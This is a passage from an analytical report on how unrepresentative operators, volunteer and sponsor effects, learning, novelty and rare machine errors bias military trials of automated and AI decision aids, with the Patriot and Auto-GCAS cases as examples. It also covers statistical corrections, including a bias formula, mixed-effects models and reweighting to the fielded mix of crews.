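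*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports on surveys and interviews with 15 experimental test pilots. All had flown the automated system under study, and they had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. Eleven drew a graph of their trust against what they saw as the system's capability. Most showed that their early trust was too low for its capability. By the end, their trust was close to the level that matched its capability, but still slightly below. Koltai and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as healthy scepticism, which the pilots described as an integral part of their training. The researchers suggest that it could come from test pilot school, from a wish to avoid the consequences of trusting too much, or from too little experience with the system.

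The graph is less informative than it looks because pilots rated both their trust and the system's capability themselves, and they recalled their early trust from memory, sometimes years later. A pilot who greatly overestimated the system could still have marked a point on the ideal line. The rise in trust is similar to what operators described at DASH 3 and has the same weakness, since nobody checked it against decisions in the cockpit.

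Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the test pilots trusted the system mainly for its lack of false alarms. They also valued its reliability, a display that warned them when the system was about to act, and a recovery manoeuvre like the one they would have flown themselves. A pilot learns all of this by flying with the system, and test pilots had flown with it far more than a squadron pilot could have in 2014.

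The evidence from operational pilots is thinner. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides cleared for release by the Air Force, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite the system's potential to save lives. It attributes later trust partly to extensive interviews with pilots and repeated design revisions. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2017) analyses a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, conducted shortly after the system entered service. The results supported a model that links use of the system to how useful and easy to use pilots find it. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational pilots during the first year of a longer study.

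These studies used different questions and measures, so a numerical comparison of the two groups' trust would be meaningless. The likely direction of the difference can still be inferred, though it probably changes over time. In the first months, test pilots would probably have trusted the system more than squadron pilots, who had heard rumours about it but had rarely, if ever, felt it take over. Pilots can switch the system off, so a programme that judged acceptance from its test pilots would have overestimated how many squadron pilots would leave it on.

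The bias could reverse after years of use. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one had already flown lower and more comfortably because of it. Koltai and colleagues warn that operational pilots might treat a safety system as a combat tool. Squadron pilots probably have less training in questioning new equipment and more reason to look for an advantage in combat, so a trial with test pilots might understate this kind of over-reliance.

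Even test pilots disagreed about the warning display. Developmental test pilots typically wanted it off by default, while operational test pilots wanted it on. Some pilots worried that the display would encourage others to fly closer to the ground. The choice of test pilot could therefore have affected the design.

### Volunteers, sponsors and developers

Motivation may bias a trial even if participants match fielded crews in skill, most commonly because the participants are volunteers. Of the 529 West Point cadets invited to take a survey, 44.6% completed it, for a bonus of 0.1% of the points in their course. Logg and colleagues reached their professionals through email lists and could study only those who chose to reply.

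The possible error equals the share of people who did not take part, multiplied by the difference in switching rates between those who did and those who didn't. Suppose the cadets who ignored the invitation would have switched as often as the public, 23% of the time instead of 14%. The rate for all 529 would be about 19%, and the gap between cadets and the public would shrink from 9 points to 4. There is no evidence that the missing cadets were like that, but when more than half of a group is missing, a moderate difference between volunteers and the rest can halve a result.

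It is hard to predict which way relying on volunteers will bias a trial. People who like AI may volunteer to try it, which would raise acceptance, but people who dislike it may volunteer to complain about it. A weapon test might attract confident operators, who tend to take less advice. If testers know how many people refused to take part, and something about them, they can at least estimate how large the error could be.

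Participants who know what the sponsor hopes for are more likely to bias results towards approval. Most of the Auto-GCAS test pilots, for example, strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and pilots said that their high opinion of the developers had increased their trust in the system before they flew it. A squadron pilot who has never met the engineers lacks that reason to trust the system. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that involving people from the programme may have introduced a "positivity bias".

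Operators have some reason to trust a machine when they respect its developers, because competent engineers build better systems. But that respect doesn't vary with the machine's performance on a given day, so it could make operators more likely to accept both correct and incorrect outputs.

In the dirty-bomb exercise, all 13 bomb-disposal and civil support participants said that they would use the system on a real mission. The laboratory that had developed the robot's software also ran the exercise, so some of this agreement may have been politeness towards the hosts. Politeness is much less likely to affect a localisation score, because a participant who wants the robot to succeed still has to find the source. Sponsor effects are therefore probably larger in ratings of trust and workload than in error rates, though extra effort to please a sponsor could improve both.

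Developers also know when the machine tends to fail. In the invented case from the start, the engineers accepted 8 of 40 wrong labels, or 20%. Suppose 30 of those errors involved combine harvesters, which the engineers knew to check, and they accepted 2 of them. They would then have accepted 6 of the other 10. If the aid were used in a region without farms, where the engineers expected none of its errors, they would accept 60% of wrong labels, three times the rate in the trial.

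Developers' inside knowledge thus makes over-reliance look rarer than it is only for failures they have already discovered. They may be no better than anyone else at handling new failures, and confidence in their own work could make them worse. A trial that replays known faults will overstate their performance most. None of the studies above measured this effect directly, so its size is a guess, but its direction for known faults is about as certain as anything in this area.

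| Who takes part | Likely bias compared with fielded crews | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who are confident in their own judgement | Over-reliance too low, under-reliance too high | Moderate: a clear difference in Logg and colleagues, but the groups also differed in age, sex and prize |
| People with extensive knowledge of AI | Switching slightly too low | Weak: a very large survey by Horowitz and Kahn, but few people at the top of the scale |
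| Civilian students and other young adults | Switching too high, too little response to information about testing | Moderate: Kahn and colleagues matched age and education, but the surveys were three years apart |
| People already skilled with the equipment | Benefit of help from the machine too low | Weak: small groups in Paleja and colleagues and in Bruemmer and colleagues |
| Technical staff who have not trained for the job | Benefit of automation too low, workload and frustration too high | Weak: five nuclear engineers |
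| Test pilots with years on the system | Trust too high at first, later misuse possibly too low | Weak: no common measure for test pilots and operational pilots |
| Volunteers | Unknown, and potentially large if many people refuse | Very weak: the arithmetic is sound, but nobody measured the people who refused |
| People who know and like the developers | Trust ratings too high, reported workload possibly too low | Weak: Koltai and colleagues warn of the bias but could not measure it |
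| Developers | Over-reliance too low for known faults, unknown for new ones | Strong reasoning, no direct measurement |

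## What does a short trial miss or distort?

Even a trial with representative crews can measure them too early. As operators use the system more, they become more skilled with it, its novelty wears off and they see more of its mistakes. These changes can push the same measurement in opposite directions, so results from a short trial may be better or worse than those in service.

### Operators who are still learning

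A learning effect is a change in performance that comes from practice during the trial. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) measured one in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*. Twenty people drove a simulated robot along a fixed route through a mock disaster site to find a victim, then drove it back. They could steer with a joystick or click on a destination and let the robot drive itself, which the researchers call autonomy. Ten participants controlled every switch between the two modes. For the other ten, the software could also switch modes. Each run included 30 seconds of sensor noise, which made the robot worse at driving itself, and 30 seconds in which the operator also had to judge whether pairs of rotated shapes were identical.

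Participants trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision before starting. They then completed the same mission five times. The experiment lasted about 75 minutes. An experimenter well practiced with the robot also drove one run in each condition as an expert benchmark.

| Average result | First run | Fifth run | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
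| Completion time, only the operator switches modes | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| Completion time, software can also switch | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |
| Time in autonomy, only the operator switches modes | 84% | 79% | 63% |
| Time in autonomy, software can also switch | 71% | 77% | 59% |

Both groups were about 10 seconds (roughly 3.5%) faster on the fifth run than on the first, and times were still falling. The groups had closed only a little more than half of the gap between their times and the experimenter's. The improvement was small, but the robot did most of the driving at its own pace, so operators had little room to go faster. Some of the gain may have come from knowing the route, since all five missions were identical.

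The spread of times shrank much more than the average did. The standard deviation fell from 23.8 to 6.1 seconds in one group and from 12.8 to 5.2 in the other. A tester who stopped after one run would have thought operators differed far more than they did an hour later. Participants in the student experiments had only minutes of practice, which may also explain some of the large differences between them.

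The effect of practice on reliance is harder to interpret. The experimenter steered by hand more than the participants did, finished sooner and hit nothing. This suggests that newcomers let the robot drive partly because they were worse at driving it, and would rely on it less with practice. But the experimenter is only one person, and the share of time spent in autonomy fell in one group and rose in the other. Neither change was statistically significant.

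Participants rated their workload only once, after the last run, so the experiment can't show whether the job came to feel easier. The group whose software could switch modes did answer more shape puzzles correctly on the fifth run (8.5) than in a baseline test without the robot (6.6), while the other group showed no such improvement. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the first group had learned to leave more of the driving to the software. But spare capacity alone shouldn't make people better at puzzles while driving than when they have nothing else to do, so practice probably explains part of the gain.

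The amount of practice operators need is hard to know in advance. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007), a guide for US Army air defence units, cites an estimate that becoming an entry-level expert in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. A two-week trial provides about 80 hours. The estimate is a rule of thumb and counts all relevant training, so an experienced battle manager who tries a new tool has already done most of the hours, unlike someone who has to learn both the job and the tool.

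### When run order looks like an effect of the system

Learning distorts results most when testers compare two conditions and run all of one before the other. A training course for staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), included in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), describes a crew that fires all its short-range shots first and all its long-range shots last. The crew gets better as it learns the system, so the weapon appears to be poor at short range and excellent at long range.

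Suppose, for illustration, that a practised crew would hit 80% of targets at short range and 70% at long range. In the trial, inexperience lowers the crew's hit rate by 25 percentage points in the first half of the shots and by 5 points in the second half.

| Condition | Short-range hits | Long-range hits | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised crew | 80% | 70% | Short range better by 10 points |
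| New crew, short-range shots first | 55% | 65% | Long range better by 10 points |
| New crew, random order | 65% | 55% | Short range better by 10 points |

DOT&E advises mixing the shots in random order. This protects a comparison from the learning effect but doesn't make the crew more experienced. In the example, it restores the correct comparison, but both hit rates are still 15 points too low.

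The same problem arises when operators work first unaided and then with an aid, as they did at DASH 1. It also affected an earlier experiment by Chiou and colleagues, in which operators sometimes did better when the software could switch modes. The researchers now attribute part of that advantage to learning.

Testers often have half of the participants try two conditions in one order and half in the reverse order. This cancels the learning effect only if practice in each condition helps equally with the other. Chiou and colleagues cite a study of shared control in which people who began with complex driving tasks showed no further learning on simple ones, while those who began with simple tasks were still learning on the complex ones. When practice transfers unevenly, half of the difference between the two transfer effects stays in the result. If using display A first improves later scores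 on display B by 12 points, and the reverse order improves scores on A by only 4, the comparison is biased by 4 points in favour of B.

DOT&E's course also includes an example test plan for the Apache helicopter that lists pilots' skill and fatigue as noise. That is reasonable if they vary at random from run to run. But skill tends to grow over a trial and fatigue over a day, so either can bias a comparison in the same way as the crew's learning in the shooting example.

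Repeating a scenario can also distort the results. According to Hawley and Mares, a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same people, because they recognise it and begin to game it. In a test, a crew's scores could then improve on the fourth run because they remember where the enemy appears. A tester might mistake this improvement for growing skill with the machine, but it would disappear in the first unfamiliar battle.

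### How quickly does novelty wear off?

A novelty effect is a temporary change in effort, interest or use that occurs because a system is new to the operator. According to research summarised in *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024), it happens because people show a stronger stress response the first time they face a challenge, which makes them concentrate more, tolerate more trial and error and judge the technology more favourably.

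The clearest measurements of the decline come from civilian health technology. *Adolescent Engagement With a Multicomponent mHealth Tool* followed adolescents given a health app and a fitness tracker. Use fell drastically after the first week, and 121 of the 159 who installed the app (76%) never opened it in the second half of the study. Yet their ratings of the app dropped only slightly between the first week and the twelfth, so a researcher who relied on questionnaires would have missed most of the decline. In *How Are Wearable Activity Trackers Adopted in Older Adults*, however, participants' positive attitudes faded along with the early increase in physical activity.

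Military measurements of this kind are hard to find. *A prospective observational study of lifestyle behaviors and biomarkers* comes close, since its participants were health workers who seem to have included active-duty personnel. The share who wore a tracking device at least 70% of the time was 59% after three months, 44% after six and 59% again after twelve. The rise at twelve months may only reflect dropout, because half of the participants had left by then. If the last figure covers only the 52 who remained, it represents about 31 people, or roughly 30% of those who started.

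Interest in a tool can grow with use instead of fading. Long and colleagues asked 12 people with scientific training to use an AI writing tool in ten sessions over three weeks. Participants took an average of 4.3 sessions to become familiar with the tool, and they rated it 12% more useful afterwards than before. Nearly all of the increase came from one feature that let users edit the instructions the tool sent to the AI model. Most studies of such tools include only one session, which would have been too short to show that feature's full value. Ratings of a military aid might rise in the same way if crews can adapt it to their own work, but an aid with a fixed display would have less to offer them as they gained experience.

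Trust can also grow with exposure. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, analysed about 200 hours of Canadian tests, from 2021 to 2023, of a small aircraft that software could fly. The crew's trust rose slowly during cruising flight, as the software kept flying more smoothly and precisely than the pilot. At take-off and landing, the test pilot's hand still hovered over the switch that turned the software off. But this evidence comes from only two test pilots and three engineers, who reviewed recordings of their own flights to estimate how much they had trusted the software. They made these estimates after the flights, which is also a weakness of the graphs that the F-16 test pilots drew from memory.

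*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time* (2026) studied blind people using a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks. It warns that short trials may misrepresent long-term adoption because early behaviour often differs substantially from stable use. This warning probably applies to crews, but the rates of decline from health apps do not. An adolescent who loses interest in an app can stop opening it, while a crew usually can't ignore an aid that is built into its console. A crew can still drop optional effort, such as opening the original image to check a label. If checking fades as app use did, a two-week trial will make over-reliance look rarer than it will be in service. However, none of these studies measured checking, and operators who might shoot down a friendly aircraft have a much stronger reason to stay careful than people using a step counter.

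### Machine errors too rare to meet

Operators can learn how a machine fails only if it fails while they are using it. Suppose a machine errs once in 500 decisions on average, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes 200 correct decisions in a row is (499/500)²⁰⁰, or about 67%, so about two in three operators would finish a trial of 200 decisions without encountering an error.

| Decisions an operator sees | Chance of meeting no error |
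|---|---|
| 60 | 89% |
| 200 | 67% |
| 500 | 37% |
| 1,500 | 5% |

Adding operators may still leave too few errors to measure over-reliance precisely. Ten operators who each saw 200 decisions would see about four wrong outputs in total. Even if they caught all four, their over-reliance rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence, because people who accept 53% of wrong outputs would still catch four in a row about 5% of the time.

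The same reasoning applies to a series of successful runs. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the results can't exclude at 95% confidence. For 60 runs, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. A crew that completes 60 runs without shooting at a friendly aircraft might therefore still shoot at one about once in every 20 runs.

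Both calculations are optimistic, because real errors are rarely independent. In the invented case from the start, the aid confused combine harvesters with artillery, so its errors would cluster around farms. Suppose the machine still errs once in 500 decisions overall, but in groups of ten. A new group then begins only about once in 5,000 decisions, and the chance that an operator sees no errors in 200 decisions rises from 67% to about 96%. The few operators who do meet a group will see the machine fail repeatedly, and may underestimate its reliability as badly as the others overestimate it.

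Testers can plant errors to make sure operators meet some, but frequent errors change the behaviour they want to measure. An operator who has seen the aid fail on one label in five has much more reason to check the next than one who has seen it succeed 2,000 times. Warning people has a similar effect. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment lacked surprise, because participants knew that the sensor noise would come, though not when. So a trial with natural error rates has too few errors to measure over-reliance precisely, while a trial with many planted errors measures it in operators who are unusually alert.

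### Patriot crews before and after 2003

The history of the Patriot air defence system shows how these problems combine. The best account comes from John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two were the fatal accidents mentioned earlier, which destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

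In the first case, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Commanders then put their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found the F/A-18.

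These failures were extremely rare relative to the number of opportunities. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a crew and its machine wrongly fire on a friendly aircraft once in a million observations, a test with 10,000 observations has a 99% chance of including no such error.

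The underlying fault was not so rare, however. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the machine's mistakes, but no test checked whether they could or measured whether they relied on the machine too much. The Defense Science Board found that operators had instead learned to trust the software.

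As of August 2026, the Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), although the system still has that capability.

After 2003 the Army also developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006 a unit prepared to test it while Hawley's team observed. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance goals. Hawley blames inadequate standards, poor feedback and too little attention to fighting air battles, the unit's main task in the test. These crews prepared for months, far longer than participants in most of the experiments above. Preparation time and completed lessons are therefore poor measures of what operators have learned.

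Hawley writes that friendly-fire losses like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. Testers rewrote many events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley argues that in such a test nobody can tell whether the results reflect the software, the crews' proficiency or both. The workload results are ambiguous in the same way. DOT&E reported that the new software increased some operators' workload and demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided, but better-trained crews might have found the same software easier.

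That criticism depends on what the test was for. Crews with the Army's usual training were arguably the right ones for predicting performance in service, but they were only half trained and so could not show what the software could achieve. That training did not improve much. In its assessment for fiscal year 2017, DOT&E found that training had left operators unprepared for complex engagements in the latest test and in the three software tests before it. DOT&E had noted in an earlier assessment that there was no money to fix the training and that management had accepted the risk to the operational test.

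Even so, a poorly trained test crew is not necessarily typical. DOT&E also recommended that future Patriot tests use units with a representative spread of soldiers' proficiency, which implies that earlier tests may not have. A formally qualified crew may not be typical either. Experts who spoke to Hawley's team called the entry-level certificate for Patriot crews a learner's permit, and Hawley and Mares warn that newly certified crews might struggle when a situation is not what it appears to be. Such a crew would presumably still count as "trained operators" under the Pentagon's current rules.

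Fielded crews may have less experience with a system than a tester would expect. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes heavy turnover in Patriot units and a personnel system that moves people on before they become fully competent. If many operators leave within a year or two, a trial with crews who have used the system for three years would be as unrepresentative as one with crews in their first week.

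Familiar test scenarios can hide a system's remaining weaknesses. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for. A short trial with a few rehearsed scenarios would miss many such incidents.

### Which way the measurements move

| Feature of a short trial | Reliance | Error | Workload |
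|---|---|---|---|
| Operators are still learning | Direction unknown | Too high | Probably too high |
| The system is still new to them | Use often too high, over-reliance probably too low | Probably too low | Direction unknown |
| The machine makes no errors | Over-reliance can't be measured | Too low | Probably too low |
| Testers plant many errors | Over-reliance probably too low | Too high in total, too low per machine error | Probably too high |

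The table compares each result with what the same crews would produce after months of ordinary use. The evidence is best for the effect of learning on operators' performance, because Chiou and colleagues measured it directly. However, they measured time, and found no significant change in collisions. The entries on workload are mostly inferences. Practice should free some of an operator's capacity, and dealing with a machine's mistakes takes effort, so a trial without mistakes leaves out part of the job. Novelty could affect workload in either direction, since people may try harder with a new system and also enjoy it more.

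The effects of learning and of novelty wearing off can cancel out in a crew's error total. In its second week, a crew may make many mistakes with the menus but check every label. By its sixth month, it may know the menus perfectly but check almost nothing, and it could still make the same number of wrong decisions. A tester who looked only at that total would conclude that two weeks had been long enough, even though training can fix the early errors and might not fix the later ones.

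Workload also does not always fall with experience in a way that makes the job safer. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation of the 2003 losses described the Patriot operator's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A trial that packs ten engagements into an afternoon leaves out the boredom, so it may overstate an operator's average workload while understating how hard it is to take control in that one minute.

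## How large can the resulting error be?

The bias from testing unrepresentative operators depends on how much the trial's mix of operators differs from the fielded mix, and on how much performance differs between the groups in that mix. Testers who can estimate both differences can work out the likely size of the bias before the trial.

### The bias in an average

Suppose testers sort operators into groups by experience. The average result in the trial is each group's mean multiplied by its share of the trial, summed over the groups. The average in service is the same sum with each group's share of the fielded crews. Subtracting the second from the first gives the selection bias:

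bias = sum over groups of (trial share − fielded share) × group mean

In an invented example, the measure is the share of a machine's errors that operators catch, and only experts take part in the trial.

| Group | Errors caught | Fielded share | Trial share | Contribution to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 10% | 100% | +81 points |
| Typical operators | 70% | 60% | 0% | −42 points |
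| New operators | 50% | 30% | 0% | −15 points |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | +24 points |

The fielded crews catch 0.1 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 66% of the machine's errors, compared with 90% in the trial. They therefore miss 34% of the errors, more than three times the trial's 10%.

A trial with only typical operators would give a result of 70%, which is much closer but still 4 points too high. The result is too high because new operators outnumber experts three to one and fall as far below the typical group as experts rise above it.

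Testers who don't know the group means can still calculate an upper limit on the bias. The bias can't exceed the share of participants who would have to change groups to match the fielded mix, multiplied by the gap between the best and worst groups. Here the limit is 90% × 40 points, or 36 points. The earlier estimate of the bias for Stinger gunners came from the same kind of arithmetic.

The formula also applies to things other than operators. DOT&E describes two tests of how well Virginia-class submarines detect mines. Even though the Navy had upgraded one of the sonars, the average detection rate seemed to drop in the second test because that test had a different mix of mines. When analysts separated the results by type of mine, the upgraded sonar's performance had not changed significantly.

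All this assumes that each group performs in the trial as it would in service. If it doesn't, there is a second term to add:

sum over groups of trial share × (group mean in the trial − group mean in service)

If the experts catch 95% of errors in a two-week trial because the system is new to them, but only 90% after a year, the second term is 5 points and the total bias is 29. Matching the trial's operators to the fielded mix removes only the first term, and the effects of a short trial are mostly in the second.

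### When experts make a machine look less useful

Many trials compare operators' performance with and without a machine. A bias that affects both averages equally cancels out in the comparison. If the machine helps some groups more than others (effect modification), the bias differs between the two averages and does not cancel.

In a second invented example, the measure is the share of all decisions that are correct.

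| Group | Without the aid | With the aid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Typical operators | 75% | 85% | 10 points |
| New operators | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| Fielded mix (10%, 60%, 30%) | 72% | 83.6% | 11.6 points |

A trial with expert crews overstates performance without the aid by 18 points and performance with it by 8.4 points. It therefore estimates the gain from the aid at 2 points instead of 11.6, an error of 9.6 points. A programme office might cancel a very useful aid on that evidence.

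If the gain were 10 points for everyone, the expert trial would estimate it correctly. More generally, a trial's estimate of an effect has a selection bias only if people's chance of taking part is correlated with the size of the effect on them (Degtiar and Rose, 2021, *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*). A trial with far too many experts can therefore still estimate the gain correctly if experts gain as much as the force does on average.

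Effect modification also depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose an aid halves everyone's error rate. Experts go from 10% errors to 5%, a gain of 5 percentage points, and new operators go from 40% to 20%, a gain of 20. A trial using only experts would correctly show that the aid halves errors, but its 5-point gain would understate the 14-point gain in a force that is 60% new operators. Testers who expect a constant relative effect should apply the trial's ratio to the force's own error rate.

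In some jobs, the effect of a tool changes sign depending on how well the worker performed before. In an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, randomly chosen customer service agents received an AI assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). On average, service became faster and customers gave higher ratings, with no significant change in how many came back with the same problem within three days. The agents with the lowest earlier ratings benefited most, but customers of the top fifth gave lower ratings and came back more often.

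Researchers who tested only top agents would have concluded that the assistant damaged service. Over-reliance is an unlikely cause, because these agents used the assistant less than others did and were more sceptical of it. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. Many military operators also have established routines for handling several tasks, although customer service is very different from air defence.

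### Why more runs can't replace more crews

A larger trial reduces random error but not bias, and the size of the reduction depends on whether testers add crews or runs.

Suppose each crew has its own long-run average, and these averages vary across the force with variance τ². This is the between-operator variance. Each run also departs from its crew's average, with variance σ². In a trial of *k* crews with *m* runs each, the overall mean includes the average of *k* crew deviations, which has variance τ²/*k*, and the average of *km* run deviations, which has variance σ²/(*km*). If the two kinds of deviation are independent, their variances add:

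variance of the trial mean = τ²/*k* + σ²/(*km*)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. In a third invented example, σ² is 0.09 and the averages of a force's crews have a standard deviation of 0.08 (8 percentage points), so τ² is 0.0064.

| 120 runs in total | Between-crew part | Within-crew part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 crews, 20 runs each | 0.00107 | 0.00075 | 4.3 points |
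| 30 crews, 4 runs each | 0.00021 | 0.00075 | 3.1 points |
| Calculation that ignores crews | Left out | 0.00075 | 2.7 points |

Extra runs reduce only the within-crew part of the sampling error. With six crews, the standard error cannot fall below 0.08/√6, or about 3.3 points, however many runs each crew flies. Thirty crews flying four runs each give a standard error below this limit.

The calculation that ignores crews greatly overstates how precisely six crews can estimate the mean. It gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either side of the mean, when the correct interval is about 11 points either side. The correct interval is wider partly because the standard error is larger and partly because the analyst has to estimate the spread between crews from only six of them.

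Similar mistakes happen in real test plans. The National Academies' *Statistical Design* reviews the Army's plan to compare a brigade equipped with the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle, with a light infantry brigade. The Army calculated that it had a better than 75% chance of detecting a fall in casualties from 13% to 10%. The reviewers objected that the calculation probably treated each casualty as independent, whereas a battle that starts badly tends to produce many. The plan had 36 missions, each with up to 120 potential casualties among friendly forces, for a total of 4,320. If casualties in the same mission had a correlation of 0.02, for example, those 4,320 would be worth only about 1,280 independent ones.

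The variance formula assumes that testers draw the crews at random from the force, that one crew's result does not affect another's, and that runs are independent apart from their crew's average. The last assumption fails if the crew is still learning. If all six crews come from one squadron, they may also share an instructor or a bad habit. If squadron averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, this adds 0.0025 to the variance and raises the standard error from 4.3 to 6.6 points. Testing more crews from the same squadron would not reduce the added variance.

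The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance. If surrogates vary as much as real crews do, 30 of them give a smaller total error than six real crews as long as their bias is below about 2.9 points. With a bias of 24 points, as in the expert trial, their error is far larger than that of six real crews. A surrogate trial gives no estimate of its own bias, so testers need evidence from elsewhere that it is small.

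### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model lets analysts estimate the two kinds of variation from the test data. For run *i* by crew *j*, the simplest version is:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁xᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here y is the result, and x is 1 if the crew had the aid and 0 if not. The fixed effects are β₀, the average result without the aid, and β₁, the average gain from it. The random effect uⱼ is how far crew *j*'s results usually lie above or below the average, with variance τ², and eᵢⱼ is the leftover variation from run to run, with variance σ². An ordinary regression leaves out uⱼ and so treats 20 runs by one crew as if they came from 20 different crews.

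*The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Medlin, Haman and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes these models as a common way to handle operational test data. Mobility Engineering Technology, a trade publication that summarises the paper, gives the example of a drone's radar that should locate ships to within 250 metres. Testers measure its accuracy on six days in one month. Each day's sea and weather make all of that day's measurements better or worse, so the model has a random effect for each day. Replacing days with crews gives the model above.

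That model still assumes that the aid helps every crew equally. Adding a term vⱼxᵢⱼ drops this assumption by letting crew *j*'s gain differ from the average by vⱼ. *In-Vehicle Human-Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (2026) compared both versions when analysing how a display affected drivers in a convoy of partly automated vehicles. The term matters for military trials in which each crew works both with and without the aid. Comparing each crew with itself removes uⱼ but not vⱼ, so the estimate of the gain still depends on how many crews took part.

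The software can vary too. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) sets out a statistical model for an experiment in which people work with four types of AI partner. Each type has ten trained copies, and each copy works with ten people. The model includes random effects for both people and copies, which widens the standard errors but lets the conclusions apply to a type of AI and not just to one copy. A trial with a single version of an AI aid can't separate the effect of the type from the effect of that version.

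Such models usually assume that the random effects follow a bell curve, which may be wrong for operators. In the pilot data for that experiment, people tended to either land consistently or rarely succeed. In a force with the same split, few crews might perform near the average.

Six crews also give a poor estimate of τ, the standard deviation between crews in the force. Even if testers knew each crew's long-run average exactly, an observed standard deviation of 8 points among six crews would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 5 to 20. A mixed-effects model doesn't correct selection bias. If it is fitted to six expert crews, it gives a fair estimate of the uncertainty about expert crews, but not about the force as a whole.

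### Reweighting to the fielded mix

If a trial includes some operators from every group, analysts can correct the mix afterwards. They calculate each group's mean separately and average the means using the fielded shares:

reweighted mean = sum over groups of fielded share × group mean in the trial

Suppose 12 crews take part in the first invented example: six expert, four typical and two new. The plain average is about 77%. Reweighting gives 0.1 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 66%, the correct figure.

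The correction makes the result less precise, because the two new crews now count for 30% of it and the six expert crews for 10%. If crews within each group vary as in the third example and each completes ten runs, the standard error rises from 3.6 to 4.6 points. The 12 crews then give about the same precision as seven crews chosen in the right proportions.

The National Academies recommended similar reweighting for the Stryker test. The Army had allocated its test missions in proportion to how often it expected each type to occur in service. The reviewers considered this unnecessary because analysts could reweight the results later. They wanted more missions of the types from which the Army would learn most. By the same reasoning, testers can recruit extra new operators if they expect that group to have the most trouble.

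Analysts also need to know the fielded mix. In its guidebook on test plans, DOT&E (2017) tells programmes to describe the intended users, including their experience and training requirements, but that description need not include the percentage of users in each group. If new operators made up 40% of the force instead of 30%, and typical operators 50%, the true catch rate would be 64%, so a reweighted figure of 66% would be two percentage points too high.

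Choosing the traits that define the groups is a more serious problem. Reweighting assumes that, within each group, trial participants perform like the fielded crews, an assumption Degtiar and Rose call exchangeability. To compare aided with unaided work, analysts must have measured every trait that both changes the machine's effect and differs between the trial and the force.

Medical studies conflict on whether experience, an obvious trait to reweight by, predicts who gains from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reviews 13 studies with results for individual readers of scans. In several of them, less experienced readers gained more from AI, although many of the experience groups contained only one reader. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) had a much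 larger sample of 140 radiologists. Among the 136 who completed a survey, AI reduced the error of the half who gained most by an average of 0.47 points on a 100-point scale, and increased the error of the other half by an average of 0.36. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would gain. If military operators are like these radiologists, most of the bias in the estimated gain would remain after reweighting by years of service.

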